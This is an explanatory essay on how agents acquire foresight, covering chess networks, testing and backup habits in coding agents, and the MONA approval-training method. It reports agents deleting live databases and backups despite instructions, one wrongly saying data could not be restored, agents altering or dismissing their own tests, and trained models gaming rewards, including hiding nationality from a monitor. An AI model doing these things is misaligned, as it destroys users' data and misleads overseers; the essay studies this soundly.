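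The full-sized network used action values. Ruoss and colleagues entered it in a tournament against AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method.

| | Policy only | Value only | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | – | 2,299 | – |

The "value only" versions of Leela and AlphaZero still evaluate every legal move once, which is a search of depth one. Searching with 400 simulations instead added 440 rating points for Leela and 478 for AlphaZero, enough to score about 93% against the depth-one version. The new network was rated 412 points below its teacher, Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per move, which was rated 2,711.

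Memorisation can't explain the network's strength, because almost every game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, yet the network solved 95.4% of the puzzles. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that it had learned an imperfect approximation of Stockfish's search that works on new positions.

The network also earned a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is why it has been described as "grandmaster-level". That rating isn't on the same scale as those in the table. Against other programs on Lichess, the network was rated 2,299 and its teacher 2,713. On that scale, a rating of 2,895 would make the network 182 points stronger than the teacher it was trained to imitate. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two sets of ratings may have drifted apart because people and programs rarely play each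 other on Lichess. Programs may also exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and people tend to resign lost positions while programs play on.

Resignations matter because the network was poor at finishing games. Its training data gave every forced win a value of 100%, whether checkmate was three moves away or thirty. Many moves in a winning position therefore looked equally good, so the network could switch between plans and sometimes drew or lost. A discount factor below 1 would favour the quicker win. Braun discounted results for this reason but did not establish how much it helped. Ruoss and colleagues instead let Stockfish choose among the top five moves once all of them seemed at least 99% certain to win, so their "searchless" player had some help from a search at the end of won games.

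### Stronger networks since 2024

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) improved on this result in *Chessformer* with a transformer designed for chess. It treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit and adapts the connections between them to the way pieces move. They trained it on games that Leela had played against itself using search. With the 2024 network's rating fixed at 2,299, the new network reached 2,374 with its policy alone and 2,466 when it evaluated every legal move. The policy used about 1/56 of the 2024 network's computation per move.

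Search is still needed even with better amortization. With Monroe and colleagues' network, the full Leela engine played more than 100 points better than it did with an older network of similar size, and it won several tournaments that included Stockfish. A good policy prior directs the search to better moves, and good value estimates make each simulation more informative.

A network trained to copy a search has two disadvantages when it plays without searching. It learns from the visit counts of a player that will search again on the next move, so those counts may favour lines that the network can't follow up by itself. Its training games also contain positions that a searching player reaches, which differ from those the network reaches alone. In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (August 2026), Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski reported trying to correct both problems by training Leela's released Chessformer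 further on games against itself, with no search at any stage.

After 2,000 training steps, the policy's accuracy on 100,000 puzzles had risen from 93.9% to 94.9%, and on forced checkmates in four moves from 77% to 81%. Its playing strength rose by about 12 points. The highest-rated version gained about 17, but it was the best of many, so part of that gain may be luck. These gains are small, and the policy remains far weaker than a search.

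To keep the network from settling too early on a few moves, Miłosz and colleagues penalised it for dropping moves that the original policy had considered promising. Without the penalty, 99.9% of its probability ended up on a single sequence of four opening moves. The results of the penalised training depended heavily on the original policy. Training fixed about 41% of errors where the original policy had given the right move a probability above 30%, but none of the 390 errors where that probability was below 5%.

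A copy of the network trained on puzzle solutions alone solved 96.8% of new puzzles, the best result in the study, but lost 258 Elo points and scored 22% against the original. Every puzzle contains a strong move to find, but most positions in a game don't, so puzzles are an unrepresentative sample of chess. Puzzle scores are useful for measuring tactics but are a poor measure of how well a policy plays a whole game.

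### How far ahead a policy reaches

Forced checkmates give a rough idea of how distant an outcome a policy can handle without search. In a mate in five, the winner makes five moves and the opponent four, and any serious mistake along the way spoils the solution. Miłosz and colleagues tested the original Chessformer on mates of different lengths:

| Forced mate in | Solved completely | Estimated accuracy on the first move |
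|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

The last column divides each success rate by the one above it to estimate how often the network finds the right first move. This assumes that after that move, a mate in five is about as hard as any other mate in four, which is only approximately true. The network seems to find the first move about three times in four when the checkmate is nine moves away, counting both sides. Its accuracy declines gradually with distance over this range.

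Miłosz and colleagues mention evidence of look-ahead inside Leela's networks, so "searchless" means only that no program outside the network is searching.

Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, trained a network to look ahead. The network starts from random symbols and revises them over 20 rounds into its next move and the positions and moves that should follow. After training on 10,000 games, it had a rating of 1,728, compared with 1,186 for a conventional network with a search of 100 simulations. Most of the benefit came from learning how moves change the board. The network chose Stockfish's move 22.1% of the time when trained to predict only its next move, 41.3% when also trained on Stockfish's continuations, and 39.5% when those continuations were replaced by random moves with the correct resulting positions.

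The 542-point lead over search reflects the weakness of the search as much as the strength of the new method. The conventional network's value estimates were poor, and when it was trained on 100,000 games, adding the search raised its rating only from 1,467 to 1,469. Ye and colleagues' network reached 1,995 with the same data, still far below Stockfish's 2,689 in their tournament. Their network represents future positions and uses them to choose a move, so it looks ahead with a built-in world model and is not strictly an example of amortized foresight.

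*Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation* (Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues, 2025) describes another program that uses little search. It reached a rating of 2,593 against versions of Stockfish set to known strengths, but it did so by looking six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and keeping the three best positions at each step. When it looked only two moves ahead, its rating was 2,115.

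### Trading training for search

A developer can use computing power to train a better policy or to search longer before each move. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. On the largest board, a network trained with ten times as much computing power could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search. This held down to a search of a single position, at which point the network was playing on its own.

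Jones had expected computing power to be much more effective in search than in training, because a search has to work for only one position, while training has to work for all of them.

Whether more training or more search uses less compute overall depends on how often the agent will act. Suppose training takes T units of compute and all the searches the agent will ever run take S. With ten times the training, the total changes from T + S to 10T + S/15, which is lower if S is more than about 9.6 times T. More training therefore saves compute for a program that will make billions of decisions, but not for one that will play only a few games.

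Hex on a 9×9 board is a small game, and Jones's program could learn to play it perfectly in under three hours on one graphics card. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found a similar relation between training and strength in Connect Four and Pentago, but this covers only the training side of the trade-off.

Braun's chess results suggest that extra training replaces much less search once a network of a given size has learned most of what it can. Over nine hours near the end of training, the network's average rating with a short search rose by only 3 points, whereas even the last tenfold increase in search added 137. Jones's networks could grow with the training budget, which probably helps explain why training replaced more search in Hex. Braun tried a larger network, but it only matched the smaller one in the time available.

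Search can't easily make up for a weak network either. Braun trained a copy with one-thirteenth as many parameters. It had a rating of 2,873 with 100,000 simulations per move, while the original reached 2,925 with 1,000 simulations per move.

Language models involve a similar trade-off between computation during training and computation during use. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) considers a model that makes k attempts at each question and succeeds if at least one is right. Training takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training text, and the attempts take 2Nk. A smaller model reduces both figures, while more training text raises only the first. Developers who expect to sample many answers should therefore choose a smaller model and train it for longer than they would if they considered only the computation used in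 training. The advice still held after further training on examples. The longer training reduces the computation each attempt requires for a given level of performance, but it doesn't replace the attempts. Someone must also be able to tell which attempt is right.

### What chess leaves out

The rules of chess don't change, so a policy that was good last year is still good today. That wasn't guaranteed for the agent with an outdated estimate of disk failures. Both players also see the whole board, which matters because, as Jacob and colleagues point out, AlphaZero's type of search isn't sound in games with hidden information. In poker, for example, the value of a bluff depends on how often the player bluffs with other hands, so a program can't evaluate each situation separately.

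Most opponents in these tests weren't looking for the network's weaknesses. Ruoss and colleagues say they can't rule out that repeated play could reveal some. In Go, adversaries have found ways to beat very strong programs.

Perhaps the most important difference is that the teacher in chess has a perfect simulator. Stockfish can calculate exactly what position follows from any sequence of moves, which is how Ruoss and colleagues could produce 15.3 billion training examples without playing any new games. Nobody can calculate exactly how a company's files will change over the next three months, so an agent working with them has to learn from an imperfect world model, from slow experience or from people.

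Even in chess, a gap in the positions the teacher covers can corrupt the training labels for other positions. To save computing power, an earlier version of Braun's system left the last part of very long games out of its main training data and searched those positions only briefly. The network then failed to finish games it was winning, and 27–32% of its games reached the length limit. The system labelled every position in such a game with a value estimate from a shallow search near the end, so errors spread back to the earlier moves. At the worst point, 36–38% of new training positions had such labels. The network learned to finish its games again after Braun restored the missing endgames, ran a full search whenever a game hit the limit, and made several other changes.

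## Habits such as writing tests and keeping backups

A habit here means a response that a situation triggers and that the agent carries out without computing its purpose. Most people who back up their files learned to do so because they or someone else had lost files, whereas a chess network can learn its foresight from a search engine with a perfect simulator.

### Learning from losses and copying from others

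Someone who loses a month's work to a dead disk may make backups for life. Learning this way is painful, especially slow when losses are rare or delayed, and impossible when the hazard kills the learner. Copying another person's habit avoids these problems, but the copier often doesn't learn the reasons for it.

John Stuart Mill relied on copied foresight to defend utilitarianism, the view that actions are right insofar as they promote happiness. Critics objected that nobody has time to calculate how an action will affect general happiness before acting. In chapter 2 of *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill replied that humanity has had its whole past to learn what actions tend to lead to. He compared this to sailors taking the Nautical Almanac to sea "ready calculated", with the positions of the sun, moon and stars already worked out by astronomers. But an almanac covers a particular year, and a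 sailor couldn't tell from an old one alone that its positions were wrong for tonight. Mill expected moral rules to need improvement too, and thought people should go back to the underlying principle when two rules conflict.

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes a copied habit whose benefit takes much longer to appear. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, separate the fibre, starch and liquid, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. This takes about a quarter of their day. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, so a woman who skipped the other steps would probably decide they were useless. The remaining cyanide could take years to cause thyroid disease or paralysis in the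 legs, and by then she would have little reason to suspect her cooking. Portuguese traders brought manioc to West Africa in the early 17th century without the processing method, and Henrich notes that chronic cyanide poisoning is still a health problem in Africa.

In this case, individual trial and error would make things worse, because the evidence comes too late to correct the mistake. Copied habits can cover longer delays than any one person could learn from, since many generations can contribute to them. But a cook who can't tell which steps matter has to copy all of them, including any that are useless.

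Language models first learn to predict text, including much code by programmers who had already lost files and released bugs, so a model's tendency to write tests begins as a copied habit. Reinforcement learning then adds habits based on the model's own results, but these habits can reflect only failures that happen before the training task ends.

Some coding agents can also store lessons outside the network. *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?* (2026) describes a procedure in which Claude Code reviews a finished session and proposes changes to the instructions it reads at the start of later sessions. A person approves each change. A typical lesson is to avoid running the tests with a tool that isn't installed. Unlike a trained habit, a written note can include the reason for a rule. But the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) warns that storing a lesson doesn't show that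 it improves later decisions.

### Habit and planning in animals and people

The two backup agents in the opening example behaved identically on an ordinary afternoon. Psychologists can tell such agents apart with a test called outcome devaluation. They train an animal to do something for a reward, make the reward worthless, and see whether the animal still does it.

In a 1982 experiment by Christopher Adams, rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. Adams then made the pellets unattractive by pairing them with an injection that caused nausea, and gave the rats the lever again. The lever now produced no pellets, so the rats couldn't learn from new experience that pressing led to something they disliked. Rats that had earned 100 pellets in training pressed less than before, as we would expect if they pressed to get pellets. Rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats whose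 pellets were still good, because with enough practice pressing had become a habit.

Habits are harder to produce in laboratory studies of people. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) found that people who had trained for three days kept responding for a snack after eating their fill of it, while people with one day of training didn't. But de Wit and colleagues (2018) reported five experiments in which longer training didn't make people less sensitive to a drop in the reward's value. Laboratory training lasts days at most, so these results are weak evidence about habits that people have practised for years.

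Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed an explanation of when habits take over. In their model, the brain has one system that searches through possible futures and another that stores values learned from experience, much like the value estimates described earlier. Each system tracks the uncertainty of its estimates, and the more certain one controls behaviour. Search makes better use of limited experience, so its estimates are more certain early in training. Stored values become more accurate with practice, while search still relies on approximations because the tree of possibilities is large. The model therefore predicts that habits will take over after long training, but less readily for actions close to the reward, where there is less to search. Both predictions fit experiments on rats.

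Researchers later used the "two-step task" to look for the same two systems in people. A person first chooses option A or B. Each option leads to its own usual state 70% of the time and to the other option's usual state 30% of the time. The person then makes a second choice, which may or may not bring a reward. Suppose someone picks A, lands in B's usual state, and wins. A person relying on simple stored values would pick A again because a reward followed it. A person using a model of the task would switch to B, which is more likely to lead back to the winning state. People's choices generally looked like a mixture of the two, and many researchers took this as evidence of two competing systems.

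Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) disputed this reading. They showed that simulated agents that always plan using a mistaken model of the task can also appear to use a mixture. When they explained the rules to people through a story that gave a reason for each transition, the choices became almost entirely model-based. Many earlier participants may therefore have been planning with the wrong model rather than acting out of habit. This weakens the evidence from the two-step task but doesn't affect the devaluation experiments, which test for habits more directly.

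Experts may plan further ahead than novices, even though they have more experience to draw on. Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) studied a game where players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4×9 board, and found that stronger players planned deeper, both in the laboratory and among users of a mobile app. They estimated planning depth by fitting a search model to people's moves, and checked the model against response times and eye movements. The depth is therefore inferred from the model, not observed directly. The result is similar to what happened with chess programs, where better learned judgement made searching more effective but didn't make it unnecessary.

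### Tests for a single fix

Writing tests is a precaution that agents could have copied from people. A test runs a piece of code and checks the result. It may help the programmer find a mistake immediately, and if it stays in the project, it can show when a later change breaks that code.

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied the immediate benefit of writing tests in 5,000 runs by six models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from 12 Python projects. An agent gets the report or request and a copy of the project, changes the code, and passes if its changes satisfy the benchmark's tests. The standard instructions recommended testing edge cases but let the agent decide how.

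| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

The three models that wrote tests most often solved the fewest tasks, but the models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that tests are useless. Comparing solved and unsolved tasks within one model doesn't show it either. Agents ran their new tests more often on tasks they failed (6.45 times, versus 4.82 on tasks they solved), but that may be because harder tasks need more testing.

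Chen and colleagues therefore changed the instructions for four of the models and ran all 500 tasks again.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks where the agent started or stopped writing tests as told | Tasks solved | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 93.2% | 359 → 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 36.8% | 371 → 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 68.0% | 317 → 304 | −49.0% |
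| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | 74.6% | 300 → 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in the number of tasks solved was statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it solved 27 tasks it had failed before and failed 27 it had solved. Kimi K2 Thinking read about half as much text without test files and solved 13 fewer tasks.

The experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Chen and colleagues also counted only new test files, but an agent that wrote none could still run the project's existing tests or check a result with a single command. GPT-5.2 may therefore have tested its work more than the 2.4% suggests.

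A more basic limitation is that SWE-bench Verified grades one fix and then discards the project. A test that would catch someone else's mistake months later adds nothing to the agent's score, so an agent trained only on such tasks would have no reason to leave good tests behind.

Many of the test files would have been little help later anyway. On solved tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 statements that print a value and only 5 that check one. Printing a value helps an agent understand what the code is doing, but it doesn't make a test fail if the value later becomes wrong.

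Outside SWE-bench, agents also vary widely in how often they check their work. *VeeReview* (2026) examined changes that agents proposed to real projects and found that the share including tests ranged from 22.0% to 45.8% across five groups of agents, though the groups mostly worked on different projects. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran its finished program in every trial, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 80% of trials, and Gemini Flash in none.

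### When agents build on their own code

In several 2026 benchmarks, agents' earlier decisions affect their later work. In *SlopCodeBench*, by Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), an agent writes a program and then extends it through three to eight stages without knowing what comes next. One task begins with a tool that searches Python files. The second stage adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that tied its first version to the details of Python has to rewrite much of it later.

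None of the 15 models completed all the stages of any of the 36 problems, and the best, GPT 5.5, passed 14.8% of the stages. The code also tended to get worse. In 77% of runs, a growing share of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already complicated, and the share of redundant code rose in 75.5% of runs.

Orlanski and colleagues then told three of the models to avoid redundant and over-complicated code. This produced cleaner programs from the first stage, but in most cases they still got worse at about the same rate. The share of stages passed fell by 2.4 percentage points on average. Asking for a written plan first reduced it by 3.6 points. Cleaner code therefore didn't improve pass rates in this experiment, although eight stages may be too few for the benefits to appear, and pass rates this low make them hard to detect.

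Models seem to learn the visible parts of good practice more easily than the parts that matter later. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared code by 20 models with human solutions to the same tasks. Fifteen of the models scored better than the human developers on conventions such as line length and naming, but all 20 scored worse on a maintainability index that takes complexity into account.

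The benchmark has 100 tasks, each covering part of a real project's history, 233 days on average. Agents had up to 20 rounds to reproduce that history, with tests run after each round. Most models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking something that had worked, and only two, both versions of Claude Opus, did so in more than half. The overall score multiplies each round's result by a successively higher power of γ, as in the discounted sums used earlier, but with γ at 1 or above, so later rounds count at least as much as earlier ones. When γ rose, models from MiniMax, OpenAI and DeepSeek fell in the rankings, while Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose.

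### Mistakes that tests miss

An agent that tests its own work can still carry a mistake forward. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 requests, with each request building on the code left by the previous ones. Hidden tests checked the agents' work on every request, but the agents didn't see the results. On average, the agents completed 95% of individual requests and 51% of chains. Claude Opus 5.5 completed the most chains, at 66.7%.

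Much of this drop would occur even if failures were independent. If each request had a 95% chance of success, only 36% of chains would get through all 20 without a failure. The observed share was 39%, and the 51% also includes chains that the agents repaired by the end. Requests made on broken code failed about twice as often as requests made on working code, which is better evidence that mistakes cause further mistakes.

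The agents submitted their work once their own tests passed, but those tests did little to reduce the chance of a hidden mistake. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether a finished piece of code was correct, the models were right only 53% of the time. Telling the agents only that a request had failed, then giving them one chance to repair it, raised the share of completed chains to 59%, but it also left more chains with something broken along the way.

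*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found much the same when agents added successive extensions to a single feature. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 83.6% of first stages but completed only 49.3% of features. Across all ten agents, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing, but only 52.7% of those stages were correct, compared with 50.4% of all stages. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agents never noticed that failure.

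In 321 of the 367 cases where an agent's tests failed at the end of a stage, the agent decided that the failure was unrelated or had been there before. Agents could check this by running the same test on the code they started with, but they did so in only 23 of the 321 cases.

The tests are weak partly because they often contain the same misunderstanding as the code. Wang and colleagues looked at 60 stages where an agent had tested every requirement, passed its own tests and still failed the hidden ones. In 34 of them, the first thing the agent got wrong was stated explicitly in the instructions. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent whose tests passed although its engineering simulation failed all six of the benchmark's checks. Another agent revised its tests until they passed and left the faulty program unchanged.

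Even so, tests that cover more of the requirements probably help. Wang and colleagues found that, among agents on the same stage, those whose tests covered every requirement succeeded 50.4% of the time, compared with 38.5% for those whose tests covered only some. But the agents that wrote fuller tests may also have understood the task better, which could explain part of the difference.

### Which good practice pays

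Keeping earlier work correct seems to matter most. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same task twice, once on top of the original developers' changes and once on top of the agents' own. Across 1,996 pairs, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower on their own code. When they also had to keep everything from the earlier tasks working, the difference was 14.0 points.

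In two-thirds of cases, the agents' earlier code failed some of the tests from previous tasks, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with all tests passing. When the earlier code passed those tests, agents were no longer at a disadvantage working on their own code. They did 2.7 points better on it, though the difference could be due to chance. Pan and colleagues conclude that agents should make sure all earlier tests still pass before they finish. This is sensible, but their agents couldn't see the tests, so the study measures the benefit of having correct code, not of habitually running tests.

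An earlier comparison, *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026), considered only agent-written code that passed the existing tests. Agents still solved fewer follow-up tasks on it than on human code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points. The clearest causes were small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors, which the tests hadn't covered. That study used older models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. With newer models, Cuadron and Gupta found that verified agent code was within 4 points of human code for every model. Passing tests is therefore a good sign, but it doesn't show that agent code is as easy to build on as human code.

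Telling an agent to follow a good procedure may not be enough if it doesn't know where to apply it. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) gave a small open model 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With its normal instructions, its changes broke 6.08% of the tests that had passed before. When they told it to write tests before the code, a method many programmers recommend, the figure rose to 9.94%. When they also gave it a map of which tests each file might affect, the figure fell to 1.82%.

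These figures depend on a few changes that broke many tests. With the test-first instructions alone, a single change broke all 352 tests for one task, while the model with normal instructions broke 4. In all three conditions, 30–33% of changes broke at least one test. In four of the five worst cases that Alonso and colleagues list, the agent with the map submitted no change, which avoids damage but doesn't fix the bug. The experiment suggests that a procedure without the right information can backfire, but it isn't strong evidence of how often.

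### Lost data and missing precautions

An agent can do damage that a test wouldn't catch. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent on the coding platform Replit. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told him that the data couldn't be restored. A separate development database would have kept mistakes in unfinished work from reaching the real records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced one after the incident.

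A more serious loss followed on April 24, 2026, at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single command to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The agent had been working in a test environment and ran into a problem with its login details. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that it tried to fix this with an access token that was meant for a limited purpose but gave it much wider permissions.

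PocketOS had backups, but the recent ones were on the same storage volume as the data, so one command deleted both. Railway's system didn't require confirmation. As Jacobs reported in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the best remaining backup was three months old, and the company began reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

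The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A language model's explanation of its own mistake isn't reliable evidence of its cause, but the company clearly lacked three precautions: a token that couldn't delete live data, a confirmation step and a backup stored elsewhere. The first two would have helped even if the agent never learned to be careful.

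Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (July 2026) describes a similar case, in which Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test one. The agent had unrestricted permissions, and backups recovered only part of the data. In Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished edit of a season.

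These cases don't show how often agents destroy data. Deleting a database that has a good backup causes little trouble and rarely makes the news, so published incidents overrepresent companies whose backups were poor.

### When a precaution works without understanding

A habit is most likely to protect an agent that doesn't understand it if the hazard is stable, the trigger is easy to recognise and the precaution takes little effort.

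A habit is reliable only while the hazard it guards against stays the same, because the habit contains no information about when it stops being useful. Bitter manioc contained cyanide long before people learned to process it, and it still does. Disks have always been able to fail, although an agent may keep making backups after the risk has become too small to matter. Software requirements change more often. In some of the project histories used by Pan and colleagues, developers had deliberately changed behaviour that an older test checked. An agent that insisted on keeping every old test passing would have refused a legitimate request.

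A habit's trigger has to be something the agent can recognise correctly at the time. The rule "Be careful with live data" fails when the agent thinks it is working on test data, as in the PocketOS case. "Before deleting any storage volume, confirm that a recent copy exists on another one" applies to both live and test data, so mistaking one for the other does less harm. A failing test is an obvious cue to run the same test on the original code, but the agents in Wang and colleagues' study mostly lacked this habit, although they had the cue.

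Cost matters because a habit also applies when there is no danger. Suppose a precaution costs c each time, a fraction p of the situations that trigger it are dangerous, and the precaution prevents a loss of L in those cases. Always taking it is better than never taking it if

$$pL > c$$

An agent that recognised every dangerous case could take the precaution only when necessary, at an average cost of pc. But if it also spends k on thinking about each case, its total cost is k + pc, so the habit is still cheaper when

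$$k > (1-p)\,c$$

Suppose that running a project's tests takes 2 minutes and that 1 change in 50 breaks something that would take 5 hours to repair later. Without the tests, repairs take an average of 6 minutes per change. Running the tests every time takes 2 minutes per change. Even if the agent never made a mistake, deciding case by case would be faster only if each decision took less than 1.96 minutes. If the tests take 8 hours, running them after every change takes far more time than it saves, so the agent needs a way to know which tests matter. Alonso and colleagues' map is meant to provide this.

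The habit must also include every step it needs to work. The Tukanoan method protects cooks who know nothing about cyanide because it is complete. PocketOS had copies of its data but had not stored recent ones separately. An agent that only checks whether a backup exists would have found nothing wrong. Practising a restore on a machine that can't access the original data would have exposed the problem, even if the agent didn't understand why backups should be stored separately.

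## Foresight supplied by a human overseer

A human overseer can rate each of an agent's actions by how well the action is likely to turn out. These ratings are usually called approval feedback, and the agent learns only to take highly rated actions. For example, an overseer who knows why backups belong on a separate machine can give a low rating when the agent skips one. The agent can then learn to make backups before it loses any files, without having to connect a backup it skipped in January with a file that disappeared in April.

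The rating serves the same purpose as the value estimate Q(s, a), but the overseer works out the long-term consequences instead of the agent. In the earlier example, an overseer who understood the disk would rate skipping a backup at −3.66 and making one at −1. Suppose the agent's estimate for skipping starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards each rating. The estimate falls below −1 after four ratings, whereas TD(0) needed about 950 episodes and many lost files. If the owner installs a better disk, the overseer can change the rating that day, but the agent needs more training before its behaviour changes.

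Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed "approval-directed agents" in 2014. Such an agent chooses an action because its overseer would approve of it, not because of consequences the agent has predicted. A team at Google DeepMind developed the idea into a training method and tested it in January 2025.

### What MONA cuts and what approval puts back

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) aims to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designer would not want. It focuses mainly on hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a sensor and later exploiting its absence. The early steps may look odd but harmless, so a person checking the agent's work could easily miss their purpose.

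Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach an agent such a hack without anyone intending it, because it counts later rewards as well as the present one:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left( r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\right] \right)$$

When the agent later gets more reward because the sensor is disabled, training credits part of that reward to the action that disabled it, so the agent becomes more likely to disable the sensor again.

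MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes the sum over later rewards. This is the same as setting γ to 0, so the overseer's approval has to supply the foresight:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left( r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \right)$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. To train a neural network this way, developers record a run, split it into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and update the network as if every step were a separate episode. A later success can no longer reinforce an earlier action unless the overseer recognized in advance how that action would help.

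If r^A equals the discounted value of the next state under the best possible policy, an agent that follows the second formula acts optimally while looking only one step ahead. An overseer might more plausibly know how well a human expert would do from the next state. With r^A set to that value, the agent picks, at each step, the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the expert. It may earn more, whereas a perfect imitator would only match the expert.

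### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA in three environments. In the first two, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, did tasks with two steps. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards in these tasks and differed only in whether the second reward could affect the training of the first step.

In the test-driven development task, the model read a short programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote code to pass those tests. Another language model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers measured real quality with separate tests that played no part in training. They kept 500 of the 1,149 problems for evaluation.

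With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. When asked to remove repeated elements from a list, it tested the empty list more than once and then wrote code that always returned an empty list. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on the separate tests. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but wrote much better code. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten random seeds. The training setup was artificial because they had told the model to act as a bad programmer. Without that instruction, it was already too good at such problems to improve.

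An example with invented scores shows why the two methods diverge. The reward for tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for code. Suppose thorough tests score 0.9 and lead to a code reward of 0.6, while trivial tests score 0.8 and lead to a code reward of 1. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, giving 0.69 for thorough tests and 1.08 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA judges the first step by the test reward alone, which is 0.09 for thorough tests and 0.08 for trivial ones, so it favours thorough tests.

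MONA would give the model no reason to avoid trivial tests if they scored as well as thorough ones. The podcast host Daniel Filan raised this with David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, in 2025. Lindner thought the grader probably somewhat preferred more comprehensive tests, although its instructions didn't ask for them. The team had not tried a grader that ignored coverage completely. MONA therefore relies on the overseer rating the first step of a hack at least slightly below honest work, even if the overseer doesn't recognise it as a hack.

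In the loan task, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. The designers did not want it to use the applicant's nationality, so a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary. To give the model an incentive to use nationality anyway, they constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the best average reward without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

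The model trained in the ordinary way scored nearly perfectly while its average monitor penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. It described one Welsh teacher with $355 left after expenses as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it warned that the applicant had very little disposable income. Changing nationalities this way across the data greatly reduced its reward. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

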